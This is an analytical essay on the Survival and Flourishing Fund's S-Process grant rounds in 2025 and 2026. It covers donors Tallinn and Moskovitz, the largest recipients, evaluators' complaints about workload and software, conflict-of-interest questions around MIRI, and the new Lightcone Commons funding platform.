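After the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of organisations that could use more money than Tallinn was giving. To produce it, SFF reran the software with larger budgets. For an extra $5 million, it used the curves that Tallinn had already drawn for his Recommenders. Those curves went no further, so SFF extrapolated for the next $10 million by dividing the money among the Recommenders in proportion to Tallinn's valuations. It published only amounts that were at least $100,000 or at least a tenth of the organisation's original request.

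The list has 55 entries, which together would receive $4.85 million of the first $5 million and $14.22 million of the full $15 million. These would gain the most:

| Receiving organisation | With $5 million more | With $15 million more |
|---|---|---|
| METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| SecureBio | $780,000 | $950,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $90,000 | $840,000 |
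| Manifold for Charity | $580,000 | $780,000 |
| FAR AI | $250,000 | $610,000 |

Most of the entries had already received a recommendation, so the extra money would mainly have let existing recipients grow. But Manifold for Charity and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which were not among the 2025 recipients, would together have received $940,000 of the first $5 million. Both seem to have narrowly missed out because money was limited, rather than on merit.

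Other evidence suggests that good applications had outgrown the budget. In 2021 Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applicants. He saw plenty by 2024 and even more in 2025, many of them growing beyond what the round could support. Tallinn wrote that SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested", and he wanted applicants to raise money more widely.

The list shows that the Recommenders saw some value in another $15 million, but not how much. It doesn't give value per dollar, so the last grants could be nearly as good as the ones Tallinn made or barely worth making. Tallinn could have paid for them himself and chose not to. On the other hand, SFF simply stopped the simulation at $15 million, and badly drawn curves may have made the software understate how much more the larger organisations could use.

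## How the 2026 evaluation went

The 2026 Main Round was the largest the Survival and Flourishing Fund had run. The fund expected it to distribute $63.64 million, compared with $34.92 million in 2025 and an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Recommenders had about 200 proposals to consider, up from about 120 the year before, and three recommenders publicly criticised the evaluation process.

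### Two donors instead of one

Nearly all of the growth came from Moskovitz, whom the call had not mentioned. Where both men contributed to a grant, SFF's list gives two amounts, apparently in the order of their names. On that reading, the published recommendations add up like this:

| Source of the money | 2025 | 2026 Main Round |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, ordinary and early grants | $25.50 million | $25.11 million |
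| Tallinn, Matching Pledges | $8.83 million | $9.00 million |
| Moskovitz | none | $29.03 million |
| Total | $34.33 million | $63.14 million |

Tallinn's contribution barely changed. The other $0.5 million in SFF's total is probably early grants that exceeded the final recommendations, which came to $0.59 million in 2025.

The round would have exceeded its estimate even without Moskovitz, since Tallinn's $34.1 million is about $6 million above the top of the estimated range. If the Theme Rounds cost what SFF estimated, Tallinn will have committed $40 million to $46 million for the year, compared with the $20 million to $40 million SFF expected for the whole call. He could pay less, because the $9 million in pledges depends on 39 recipients raising money from other donors.

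Tallinn contributed to all 115 entries on the list and Moskovitz to 70, but Tallinn's share of a joint grant is often tiny. Dovetail, a research group, was recommended $1 million from Moskovitz and $19,000 from Tallinn. For SecureBio, which works on biosecurity, the amounts were $896,000 and $31,000. Many of these small sums are probably Tallinn's early Speculation Grants. If so, Moskovitz was effectively the only donor to some of these organisations once the round began.

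Tallinn and Moskovitz made their largest commitments to different organisations. Tallinn's were to Oath Technologies ($2.7 million), METR ($2.2 million, mostly as a pledge) and Atlas Computing ($2 million). Moskovitz's were to Lightcone Infrastructure ($3 million), the Effective Institutions Project ($1.7 million) and the AI Alignment Foundation ($1.5 million). The list doesn't show whether the donors disagreed about these organisations or trusted different Recommenders.

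### Who received the most

| Recipient | Tallinn, grant | Tallinn, pledge | Moskovitz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $178,000 | $493,000 | $3,011,000 | $3,682,000 |
| Oath Technologies | $2,732,000 | none | $243,000 | $2,975,000 |
| Atlas Computing | $2,049,000 | none | $727,000 | $2,776,000 |
| METR | $775,000 | $1,426,000 | none | $2,201,000 |
| Effective Institutions Project | $133,000 | $336,000 | $1,723,000 | $2,192,000 |

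These five account for 22 percent of the money, a slightly smaller share than the top five had in 2025. The median recommendation rose from about $240,000 to $329,000. Eighteen entries were for at least $1 million, and another eighteen were for less than $50,000.

Oath Technologies and Atlas Computing both receive their money through Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up new research organisations. Together they received 19 percent of the $25.11 million that Tallinn gave without a matching condition. That is a large share for two projects with the same host, although SFF's list describes both grants only as general support.

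The organisations that did best in 2025 had very mixed results a year later:

| Recipient | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $1,305,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | not listed |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | not listed for its own work |
| SecureDNA | $1,500,000 | $692,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | $3,682,000 |

MIRI does appear as the charity that receives money for two other projects, AI Impacts ($351,000) and the Eisenstat Research Program ($500,000).

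About 58 percent of the 200 proposals that reached the Recommenders in 2026 received money, down from about 73 percent of 120 in 2025, even though the budget had nearly doubled. Weak additional applications could explain some of the drop. But Zvi, who served in 2026, thought the opportunities were much better than in earlier rounds, so a good proposal probably faced stronger competition too.

The list does not break down the money by Track, so readers cannot tell from it whether the Freedom panel again directed several times its estimated budget.

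### How much went to AI

Between 73 and 91 percent of the recommended money went to AI work. The range is wide because many recipients are new or work on several subjects. Groups that clearly work mainly on something else received $5.7 million, or 9 percent. Another $11.2 million went to groups with mixed work or no obvious main subject, including Oath Technologies and the Foresight Institute. The 2025 figure was 81 percent by a similar count, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* put it at 86 percent, so there is no sign of a large shift.

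The mix of grants outside AI did change. Two organisations that work on extending human life, the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and Less Death, received $2.1 million between them, compared with $220,000 for the longevity project on the 2025 list. Biosecurity funding fell from $2.3 million to $1.6 million. Funding for ALLFED, a charity that plans how to feed people after a global disaster, rose from $30,000 to $673,000.

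Moskovitz provided about four-fifths of the $5.7 million. Without his money, the Main Round would have come much closer to funding only AI.

The Theme Rounds will probably add more money for other causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised recommendations from those rounds by the end of November, and its website did not yet list any in mid-November.

### Thirty hours for 200 proposals

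SFF told Recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work. In July, during the round, a Main Track member whom a fellow Recommender calls Zach published *SFF is very suboptimal*. Zach wrote that the compulsory tasks alone took much more than 30 hours and that doing them well took even longer. In one of these tasks, Recommenders had an hour to glance at the top of 150 to 200 applications, or 18 to 24 seconds for each, and rate their interest in each from 0 to 4.

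Ethan Ashkie, the chief executive of SFC, replied in the comments that Recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. He said the required workload was the same as in 2025 except for the 80 extra proposals to skim.

Zach also mentions the requirement of 50, so the two agree about the rules. But the rules are hard to follow in 30 hours. In 2024 the meetings alone took nine to twelve hours. If they took as long in 2026, a Recommender who finished the skimming in an hour would have had 17 to 20 hours left, or 20 to 24 minutes for each of the 50 proposals. In that time the Recommender would have to read a long application, check its claims, discuss it with colleagues and draw a curve.

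Keeping the requirement at 50 also meant that each proposal got less attention. Twelve Recommenders who evaluate 50 proposals each produce 600 evaluations, an average of five per proposal if there are 120 proposals but only three if there are 200. Some Recommenders will have done more than the minimum. But the S-Process is supposed to help unusual projects that only one person loves, and that person is less likely to be among three evaluators than among five.

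Zvi had experience from three earlier rounds and had already evaluated many of the applicants, but he still felt badly short of time. He has consistently spent more than 30 hours on SFF rounds, sometimes several times more. He complained that the procedures made Recommenders return to every application repeatedly, with little benefit, and do many small tasks at separate times. Even with extensive notes, he could not keep so many applications in his head, and he thought the process "was clearly breaking down".

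A conscientious Recommender would find it hard to stop at the 30 hours SFF asked for, because so much money is at stake. Divided equally among twelve people, the Main Round's recommendations come to $5.3 million each, or about $175,000 for each of those hours. The true figure is a little lower because the Synthetic Mean Recommender directs some of the money. Zvi points out that a Recommender may be allocating as much as they will earn in their life.

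Zach and Ashkie disagreed about whether Recommenders divided up the applications, which could save them time. Zach wrote that everyone evaluates every application except those they already know don't interest them, and that the system offers little help with dividing them up. Ashkie answered that Recommenders did divide them, using tools in the software to mark their interest and claim some applications for deeper investigation.

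Both accounts could be accurate. One Recommender can claim a proposal and investigate it for the group, but every other Recommender who might fund it still has to draw their own curve. They can read the investigator's notes, but adopting the investigator's conclusion would mean giving up the independent judgement that SFF invited them for.

### Software faults and missing notes

Zach found the software hard to navigate, and he thought it showed the wrong information about applicants. Applications with special characters in their names wouldn't open at first. His more serious complaints were about the skimming task, the proposal names, and his notes. Ashkie answered all three.

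Zach said that bugs initially made it impossible to complete the skimming task. Ashkie knew of one such bug, which affected three of the 200 proposals, and said that SFC fixed it within a day of hearing about it.

Zach also objected that the software gave proposals confusing or even incorrect names, which he believed were AI-generated, and often hid the names applicants had chosen. Ashkie corrected him, saying that people had assigned the short names by hand because so many organisations have similar names. This doesn't answer the complaint that the names were confusing.

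The loss of notes was potentially the worst problem, because a Recommender's reasoning can influence both colleagues and the Funder. Zach wrote that the software usually saved his changes but regularly deleted them. SFC keeps a log of every edit, and Ashkie found one case in which a note of Zach's had reverted to an earlier version and three in which a note had lost some of its text. Ashkie offered to send Zach the missing passages, so the log limited the damage, at least for a Recommender who noticed that something was missing.

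Zach accused SFF of not trying to be good, partly because it apparently didn't interview its users. Ashkie replied that SFC does interview users and would benefit from doing more. He also mentioned a bug-reporting channel and meeting time set aside for technical problems, and promised to collect feedback from Recommenders as the round ended. By mid-November he had published an update, *What to Expect from SFC*, which SFF said covered improvements to tools and procedures, among other subjects.

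Zvi was more positive about the software. He said that the 2026 round had better tools than earlier ones, including AI tools, and that improvements during the round were already making a big difference, though he thought Zach's specific criticisms were valid. Zvi was comparing the process with three earlier versions he had seen, while Zach, a first-time Recommender, judged the software by whether it made his work easier.

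It isn't clear how the rest of the panel felt. Zach predicted that at least three of the other five Main Track members would call the experience negative overall if SFF asked them soon afterwards. One other member of the round endorsed his post in the comments, but people with complaints have more reason to comment.

One commenter thought the post would damage SFF's reputation and that Zach should have sent SFF a private note instead. Another gave SFF some credit for the post's existence, since foundation evaluators hardly ever criticise their employer in public. SFF's Recommenders probably find it easier to be candid because they are outside evaluators, not permanent staff.

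### Long applications and AI summaries

Zach doesn't think he read a single application in full, because they were so long. He says Recommenders often used AI summaries instead. This saves time, but if several Recommenders rely on the same summary and it leaves out a serious weakness, all of their curves will be too high. The S-Process can't easily correct this, because the Recommenders' agreement would look like independent support for the project.

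He would prefer shorter applications that Recommenders actually read. He believes that SFF's form is unusually long, even for a grant application, and discourages some promising projects from applying. A commenter used to the US National Institutes of Health, where an application can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's form much easier but noticed many near-duplicate questions.

Ashkie defended the form's length as a way to filter out low-effort applications. He argued that a shorter form would attract more of them, and that they would compete with careful applications for attention. He said SFC was looking for ways to make applying easier without attracting even more low-effort applications.

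That concern is reasonable in a year when the number of proposals rose by two-thirds. But length is a crude filter that mainly selects for people with time to write. It deters a busy founder more than a mediocre applicant who can get an AI model to fill the pages. SFF also already has another filter, because Speculators see applications before the Recommenders do. And SFF could remove the near-duplicate questions without attracting people who had put no thought into their projects.

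### The five-month wait

The Main Round happens only once a year and takes about five months from the deadline to a decision. Zach argued that many projects can't start or expand until they have funding, such as enough to operate for at least a year. An applicant's plans can also change a lot in five months, so the Recommenders may be evaluating an outdated description of the project.

Ashkie pointed to the $8 million in Speculation Grants that Speculators approved in April and May. This was about two-fifths of their combined budget, so the early grants are a substantial part of SFF's work. Divided among 200 proposals, though, it would be $40,000 each, which could keep a small project going until the autumn but would rarely be enough to hire a team.

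Zvi likewise thought the process moved slowly while events were speeding up. A shorter round would leave Recommenders even less time to evaluate proposals, unless they had fewer of them or better help.

### What the Recommenders didn't know

Some of Zach's criticisms would apply even if the software worked perfectly. He wrote that most Recommenders have never done the job before and get little training. Nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. Professional grantmakers often know things about an organisation that Recommenders don't, such as why another funder turned it down. Zach also considered several of his colleagues predictably bad choices, but did not name them.

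He thought Recommenders gave too little attention to an applicant's runway, or how long it can operate on its existing funds. Two equally good charities may need very different treatment if one will run out of money in January and the other has enough for three years. The software did not display this information prominently.

Zach also considered what other donors would do, particularly Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Suppose an institute needs $2 million and Good Ventures will cover whatever other donors don't. If SFF gave $300,000, the institute would still end up with $2 million, and Good Ventures would spend $300,000 less on it. SFF's money would do more for a good project that Good Ventures wouldn't support. According to Zach, Good Ventures is often happy for other AI safety donors to choose grants this way.

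Moskovitz's participation should make such overlaps easier to avoid, because he can find out what his own foundation plans to fund. But Zach's complaint was about the Recommenders, whose curves would still be wrong if they drew them without that information.

He also suggested, more tentatively, that SFF faces adverse selection, because organisations that other funders have rejected are especially likely to apply. Some of them will be good projects that those funders overlooked, but others will have faults that only a funder who knows them well would see. Recommenders with 20 minutes for each proposal will struggle to tell them apart.

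Zvi also pointed out that a Recommender has to combine many conflicting considerations into a single number, the value of the next dollar. One charity might have an excellent plan but plenty of money, while another has a weaker plan and will close without a grant. He did not know how to solve this problem. Separate scores for each consideration would make the reasoning clearer but add even more work.

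Zach nevertheless guessed that SFF's grants achieve "probably over half" of the value a better system could get from the same budget. He called the funding decisions moderately good and thought SFF was clearly better than having nothing in its place. He wrote this before the funders decided on the 2026 grants, so he based these judgments on past rounds, his expectations for this one and his view of how the process works.

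Even this fairly generous estimate implies, at its lowest, that a better process could double the good done by the round's $63.64 million. Doubling the budget would probably achieve less, since the best projects tend to get money first. But the estimate is one evaluator's guess, and nobody has measured the results of SFF's grants well enough to check it.

### The advocacy policy

SFF also tried to change which applicants were eligible while the round was under way. The only public description, in *SFF is very suboptimal*, mentions confusing new policies, including some "aimed at avoiding funding a large fraction of 'advocacy' projects". This could mean a limit on advocacy's share of the funding or a rule excluding most advocacy projects. A limit would still let the best campaigns compete for funding, while an exclusion could remove an excellent campaign before anyone had compared it with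 the alternatives.

It is also unclear what SFF counted as advocacy. An organisation that lobbies for a particular bill would surely qualify, but a research group that publishes a report and explains it to politicians might not.

Zach objected that the policies wasted evaluators' time and caused uncertainty for several groups. A Recommender might spend an hour on a proposal that turned out to be ineligible, and a charity might not know whether to look for money elsewhere. He also thought SFF could miss good grants.

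Ashkie's reply did not address the policy. SFF may have been cautious for legal reasons, since American charities can do only limited lobbying and cannot support candidates for office. It might also have worried that a fund known for campaigning would find it harder to attract donors or evaluators with different politics. Both explanations are guesses. It would be surprising if Tallinn opposed advocacy in general, since he publicly campaigns for a moratorium on training new models.

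The other Recommender who endorsed Zach's post wrote that SFF had suggested waiting until September, when it would have a final policy, before writing about "the thing I was most concerned about". The Recommender didn't name the concern, but it was probably the advocacy policy. In mid-November, SFF's homepage had no announcement of a final policy on advocacy. Its description of Ashkie's update mentioned how SFC "relates to risk and autonomy", which may be connected.

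The results show that there was no complete ban on funding groups that advocate an AI pause. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,497,000 for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for an international pause in developing the most powerful AI, and $38,000 for PauseAI's German branch. Tallinn and Moskovitz both contributed to the larger grant.

Several organisations that lobby or campaign did much worse than in 2025. The AI Policy Institute, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund received recommendations totalling $4 million in 2025, but none got money for its own work in 2026. The policy may have kept them out, or the Recommenders may have preferred other projects. SFF doesn't publish the names of unsuccessful applicants, so some of the three may never have applied.

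## Competing evaluators or a foundation

A rich donor without the time to choose charities can hire a foundation, give it money and general direction, and leave the details to its staff. The donor can still follow its grants and intervene if the foundation seems to be making a serious mistake. Under the S-Process, several evaluators instead compete in every round for shares of the donor's budget.

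*Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, an essay from July 2026, compares the two methods without deciding which is better. Its author knew SFF from experience and blamed the fund's problems mostly on bad execution, so the faults of the 2026 round may be weak evidence against the method itself. Oliver Habryka, who was then building a new S-Process platform, commented on a draft, and the essay includes some of his replies.

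### The case for competition

Several people with different views should find good projects that one institution would miss. Zvi expects that new donors who take the usual route will give heavily to safe, familiar charities and to regranting organisations, which pass on other people's donations. He thinks those organisations tend to be bureaucratic and conservative, to make the same mistakes as one another, and to overlook small or strange projects. The July essay mostly accepts this argument, but notes that an excellent foundation could also fund the best ideas from several perspectives.

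The benefit depends on how differently the evaluators think. If a strange but excellent project has a 10 percent chance of winning over any one evaluator, a foundation with a single programme officer will fund it 10 percent of the time. With six independent evaluators, the chance that at least one will back it is 47 percent, and with twelve it is 72 percent. If all twelve think alike, it is still 10 percent. (Harmful projects also find supporters more easily when there are more independent evaluators.)

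Tallinn's past grants show some variety. Habryka's examples in *Lightcone Commons* include a campaign for the legal rights of rivers, longevity research, pronatalist.org and Palisade Research's work on existential risk from AI. A single foundation strategy would be unlikely to cover all four. But about four-fifths of SFF's 2025 money went to AI, so the evaluators seem to disagree more about how to reduce the danger from AI than about whether to concentrate on it.

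Competition also gives evaluators little lasting power. Habryka says philanthropists and their foundations often want different things. A foundation has permanent staff and a reputation to protect, and replacing its leaders can be slow and unpleasant. A Recommender's authority lasts for one round, and Tallinn can reduce it to nothing before the round ends without firing anyone.

Some people keep their influence from year to year, including SFC's staff, the Speculators and whoever helps Tallinn choose the Recommenders. A foundation's donor can also overrule it. The practical difference is that a foundation keeps making grants if its donor does nothing, while each S-Process round needs the donor to decide again whom to trust.

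That makes the S-Process responsive to the donor, but it takes some of their time. For his new platform, Habryka estimates that donors will need two or three hours if they bring a trusted evaluator, about ten if they have to work out whom to trust, and about fifty if they want to pick the charities personally. Ten hours isn't much for someone giving away $5 million, but it may not be enough to tell a good evaluator from one who is merely persuasive.

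The essay's most serious objection is probably that evaluators who compete for money have a reason to recommend grants the donor will like. Foundation staff do this too, but the author expects it to be worse when the donor is closely involved and the evaluators know they are competing. If every Recommender tried to guess Tallinn's opinions, he would be paying a dozen people to agree with him, and the variety that justified the method would disappear.

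Habryka answers that the evaluators criticise one another. People at a foundation share a reputation, so they can easily come to protect each other and present a united front to the donor. A Recommender with a different worldview has less reason to do that and can tell the donor that a colleague's favourite project is a bad idea.

This is a good answer if the evaluators have time to study one another's recommendations and are willing to criticize them bluntly. In 2026 they were very short of time. They also work in a small field, where a rival they criticize this year may evaluate their own charity next year.

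### What a permanent staff can do

A foundation can make a large grant at any time and can make unusual promises, such as guaranteeing a charity's rent for five years. SFF's Speculation Grants offer some of that speed, but mostly for smaller sums.

Foundations are also better at keeping secrets. A charity investigating a security flaw at an AI laboratory might not want a dozen evaluators to read about it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets Recommenders publish their own inputs if they respect applicants' privacy and other Recommenders' anonymity. Tallinn can still make a private grant outside the process, but he then loses the competing evaluations the process was meant to provide.

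The essay also argues that a foundation can steer the organisations it funds. For example, it could offer $1 million to a group that tests AI models, on condition that the group takes no money from the companies whose models it tests. A Recommender can ask for the same thing, but the group has little reason to listen because it doesn't know how much money the Recommender controls or whether they will return next year. Restricting a grant to a particular purpose is possible in theory but awkward in practice.

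Continuity also lets one person at a foundation take responsibility for a charity, follow its work, give it advice and explain what the foundation thinks of it. The charity can then plan with some idea of what its funder will do. Under the S-Process, each Recommender who might want to support the charity has to evaluate it.

The essay claims that "SFF has no institutional knowledge" and expresses doubt that an S-Process could match Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has handled more than a billion dollars of Moskovitz's grants. Habryka thinks his version could do much better than Coefficient Giving at this, but admits it is "pretty unproven".

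A commenter called the essay's claim about SFF an overstatement, writing that three to six of the six to twelve Recommenders usually return and that SFC's paid staff and the Speculators also carry knowledge from one round to the next. The published names are consistent with that return rate. Three of the six Recommenders SFF named in 2024 served again in 2025, and some of the anonymous ones may have returned too. But the knowledge these people carry over helps only if they looked at the charity in question. If only one Recommender knew about a dispute on a charity's board and that person doesn't return, the next panel may never hear of it.

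Another commenter raised active grantmaking, in which a funder decides that a project should exist and looks for people to run it. Someone who serves as a Recommender for three months and then returns to another job can't do this or promise money on the funder's behalf. A third commenter had tried active grantmaking in reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in human reproduction. Each grant took at least days of work, and more often weeks or months, and much of that work could be wasted without a reasonably firm budget. This commenter also mentioned the Rockefeller Foundation, which helped create molecular biology by providing money, recruiting people and building institutions.

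Speculators could do some of this, since they have budgets and aren't tied to a single round. But the reprogenetics commenter thought the sums were too small, because biology projects tend to need hundreds of thousands of dollars rather than tens of thousands. A Speculator with $500,000 could afford only one or two such projects. This is a particular problem for the human self-enhancement theme, where few organisations may be ready to apply.

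Competition also takes effort that foundation staff could spend finding projects. Recommenders have to explain themselves to the donor and make their recommendations look better than their rivals'. In 2026, SFC's software suggested improvements to their notes, using a checklist of seven features that had made earlier notes useful. Habryka replied that bureaucracies require a lot of pointless work before making a grant, and the essay's author agreed.

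A donor can invite professional grantmakers to join an S-Process, so the essay does not count the skill of foundation staff as a decisive advantage. A donor can also use both methods. Moskovitz still gives through Coefficient Giving, and in 2026 he joined SFF's Main Round. That arrangement makes sense if the foundation handles long relationships and private work while the competing evaluators look for projects it has missed, but less sense if they all evaluate the same well-known charities.

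### What applicants learn to do

In his account of the 2021 round, Mowshowitz wrote that the S-Process gave charities good reason to ask for a lot of money, make their work easy to understand and know insiders.

Asking for a lot of money helped applicants because Recommenders drew simple curves at the time. A legible project is one that a busy stranger can quickly understand and defend to others. A policy institute with a clear plan and well-known supporters is legible, while a mathematician's promising but half-formed idea is not. Knowing insiders helps because a friend on the panel can fill in what the application leaves out or make sure somebody reads it properly.

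Mowshowitz was especially suspicious of applicants who wanted to gather money and influence first and find a use for them later, because he expected many of them to want money and power for their own sake. He nevertheless thought that SFF's evaluators had done their job with unusual integrity.

Foundations create similar incentives, since an applicant has to make sense to a programme officer and it helps to know one. Competition among evaluators ought to make connections less important, because an applicant needs to interest only one of a dozen people and the panel changes every year, but an outsider gains very little if those dozen all know the same people.

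His later accounts revise parts of this. More flexible curves have removed most of the reward for inflating a request. Good applicants are also no longer scarce, which probably makes legibility more valuable. An evaluator with 20 minutes to spare can more easily support a project that takes five minutes to understand.

Zvi says the only change to the core process since 2021 is the preliminary stage, in which Speculators decide which applications to admit. Forty Speculators should know more people than twelve Recommenders do, so this may help some outsiders. But SFF names fewer than half of the Speculators, so an applicant with no contacts in the field can't tell who most of them are.

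Zvi has become less worried about how the role affects evaluators. He warns new donors that they may find it hard to have normal friendships or honest conversations once others know they are giving money away. He feared something similar would happen to him, but it hasn't after four SFF rounds. It could still happen to a less experienced evaluator, or to one who hands out money all year.

He thinks the opening parts of his 2021 account are still highly relevant. A reader commenting on his 2026 post asked whether applicants should study and imitate the projects that usually get funding, or whether that would count as gaming the system. Imitation is sensible for an applicant who needs money, but it is a problem for a donor who wants unusual projects, because the applications will start to look the same before any evaluator has read them.

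### Conflicts of interest and MIRI

The people best qualified to evaluate AI safety charities often run one, used to work for one, or have friends who do. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) advises donors and also asks them for $650,000 for Balsa Research, a policy group he works with. He is open about this, but it shows how hard it would be to find knowledgeable evaluators who have no stake in where the money goes.

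When an SFF Recommender declares a conflict, the other Recommenders vote on whether that person should stay out of the decision. This lets the panel distinguish a serious conflict from a trivial one, such as having once spoken at a charity's conference. But the voters are colleagues, who may have conflicts of their own and want similar leniency. A recused Recommender may also have already influenced the decision by explaining the charity's strategy to the panel or criticising its competitors.

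MIRI is the most obvious test. Two of the six Main Track Recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI. MIRI's recommended funding in that round was $1,607,000, but only $46,000 of it came through their panel. The rest came through the Freedom Track.

This looks reassuring at first. The Main Track directed $14.97 million, or about $2.5 million per member. If Bourgon and Soares had average budgets, they would have directed about $5 million between them, and their panel sent MIRI less than 1 percent of that amount. There would be much more reason to worry if the Main Track had supplied most of MIRI's money.

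But the small figure does not show that the two MIRI leaders stayed out of the decision, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement doesn't record who recused themselves from what. The other four members may simply not have been keen on MIRI. Or the software may have allocated the Freedom Track's money to MIRI first, and so much of it that further money looked less useful to the Main Track. If the two leaders knew that the Freedom Track liked MIRI, they could have spent their own budgets elsewhere without costing MIRI anything.

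Such uneven contributions are also common where there is no obvious conflict:

| Organisation | Main Track | Freedom Track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $1,607,000 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $1,014,000 |
| Encode AI | $12,000 | $504,000 | $516,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $1,311,000 |

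The Main Track supplied 3 percent of MIRI's recommendation, 1 percent of PIBBSS's and 2 percent of Encode AI's, so MIRI's figures look like those of any other organisation that the Freedom Track particularly liked. By contrast, the Freedom Track supplied only 2 percent of Lightcone's money, although Mowshowitz, who sits on the board of Lightcone's former parent organisation, was on that panel. Careful recusal might explain this, but it might equally be a coincidence.

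MIRI was also to receive half of the $593,000 recommended for the Eisenstat Research Program, on the programme's behalf. The Main Track contributed $251,000 of the $593,000. A charity that holds money for another project can't spend it on its own work, though it may charge a fee. The connection is therefore much weaker than a grant to MIRI itself, but a good conflict rule should still cover it.

Most of the recommendation for MIRI was a Matching Pledge, which provides a partial check from outside the panel because MIRI had to raise $1,392,000 from other donors by the end of 2025 to collect all of it. Some of those donors were probably longstanding supporters, but their decisions did not depend on Bourgon or Soares being on the panel.

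Anonymity protects evaluators from lobbying and lets them be frank, but it also prevents readers from checking every possible conflict of interest. Two Main Track members and one of the three Freedom Track members were anonymous, and the Freedom Track panel supplied nearly all of MIRI's money.

The figures make it unlikely that two MIRI leaders simply used their own budgets to fund MIRI, but they don't rule out subtler influence. SFF could partly answer that question by rerunning the software without Bourgon's and Soares's curves and publishing how much MIRI would have received. SFF already removes a Speculator's own curves when it values that person's grants. The rerun would still include any effect of what the two said in meetings, but it would be far more informative than the division between Tracks.

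### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a platform that opens the S-Process to many donors. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, runs it. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join, and donors can leave at any time before they commit to the final grants. *Lightcone Commons* gives a tentative list of funders for the first round:

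| Funder | Planned contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if other funders gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $3 million and at least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

These add up to about $24.3 million, near the top of the $15 million to $25 million that Habryka expected. Without Moskovitz, the others would have offered about $9.3 million, slightly less than Tallinn required, so Tallinn might not have given his $10 million.

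The platform tries to solve a problem between donors. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* points out that investors want to be first into a good company because early shares are cheap, whereas donors want to be last, because if somebody else pays for a good charity, they can spend their own money on something only they care about. Habryka calls philanthropy "one of the most cursed games" in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation published by Chen.

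The platform addresses this by splitting costs in proportion to budgets. Everyone can see the proposed split, and whenever one donor changes a budget or priority, the others may respond. The round ends only when all the donors approve. If they keep making changes without agreeing, Habryka can propose a compromise or remove a donor. Splitting costs this way makes sharing easier, but a donor can still leave a popular charity off their list and hope that the others pay for it.

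For applicants and evaluators, the platform differs from SFF in several ways:

| | SFF's Main Round | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | once a year | every three months |
| Wait after the deadline | about five months | about two months |
| Application | long form | four required sections, open to later edits |
| Individuals | need a fiscal sponsor | can apply directly |
| Way into the round | usually a Speculation Grant | no early grant needed |
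| Evaluators' duties | skim every application and attend meetings | neither |
| Matching | the software gives a boost | no special treatment |
| Separate panels | Tracks and Theme Rounds | none |

Many of these changes address complaints about SFF. Evaluators can stick to subjects they understand, as Zvi planned to do. They can also stay on from round to round and update their old priorities instead of starting again. In future rounds, they will see comments that earlier evaluators chose to share. Both changes should help with institutional memory. Staying on also gives evaluators more time to get to know a charity, though they can't promise it money for the next year.

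A commenter objected that applicants might still wait two to five months, depending on when they applied. Habryka replied that the wait in later rounds would average closer to two months and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027. In the meantime, donors can give individuals a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 allocated to that project in the next round goes back into that person's budget. This lets projects start early, as Speculation Grants do, and gives the platform some capacity for active grantmaking.

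Removing the Speculators also removes a filter. Lightcone's staff now read each application first and give it star ratings, subject tags and a score from Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. Evaluators don't have to follow the ratings, but with hundreds of applications to choose from, they may well start with the highest-rated ones. One commenter asked whether the staff's criteria would end up determining where much of the money goes.

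Legibility still matters, perhaps in a cruder form. One evaluator expects to read any application that contains the phrase "superintelligence risk" or "superintelligence alignment", so an applicant who knows this can add either phrase to get that evaluator to read their application.

Habryka dropped the Tracks because he thought they were too opinionated for neutral infrastructure, but funders can still build something similar on top of the platform. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications to a fund sponsored by the non-profit Ought, and those applications also enter the standard round. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) planned small grants through the platform for research on corrigibility (making AI systems accept correction from people).

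The fees give evaluators and Lightcone a new incentive to increase donations. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money they direct and Lightcone receives 3 percent, with discounts for large donors. An evaluator who attracts $2 million earns up to $40,000. One who persuades a donor that most applicants are bad and that the donor should keep the money may earn nothing, even if the advice is very useful. Lightcone could collect up to $2.4 million a year from four rounds of $20 million. Paying evaluators properly is reasonable, since the work is hard, but this method of payment worsens the problem of evaluators trying to please donors.

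Conflicts of interest are at least as common as at SFF. The seven evaluators confirmed for the first round included Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of MIRI; Habryka, whose organisation runs the platform and raises money from donors; and Caleb Parikh, who leads both of the funds in the table. The announcement includes no rule on when an evaluator must stand aside. By default, though, donors can see how every evaluator orders their priorities, so they would notice if Soares put MIRI first and could judge that for themselves.

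The public may see less because funders and evaluators can choose whether to publish their grants and priorities, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. This makes private grants easier, which answers one of the July essay's objections, but it could prevent outsiders from doing even the limited check that SFF's figures allow for MIRI.

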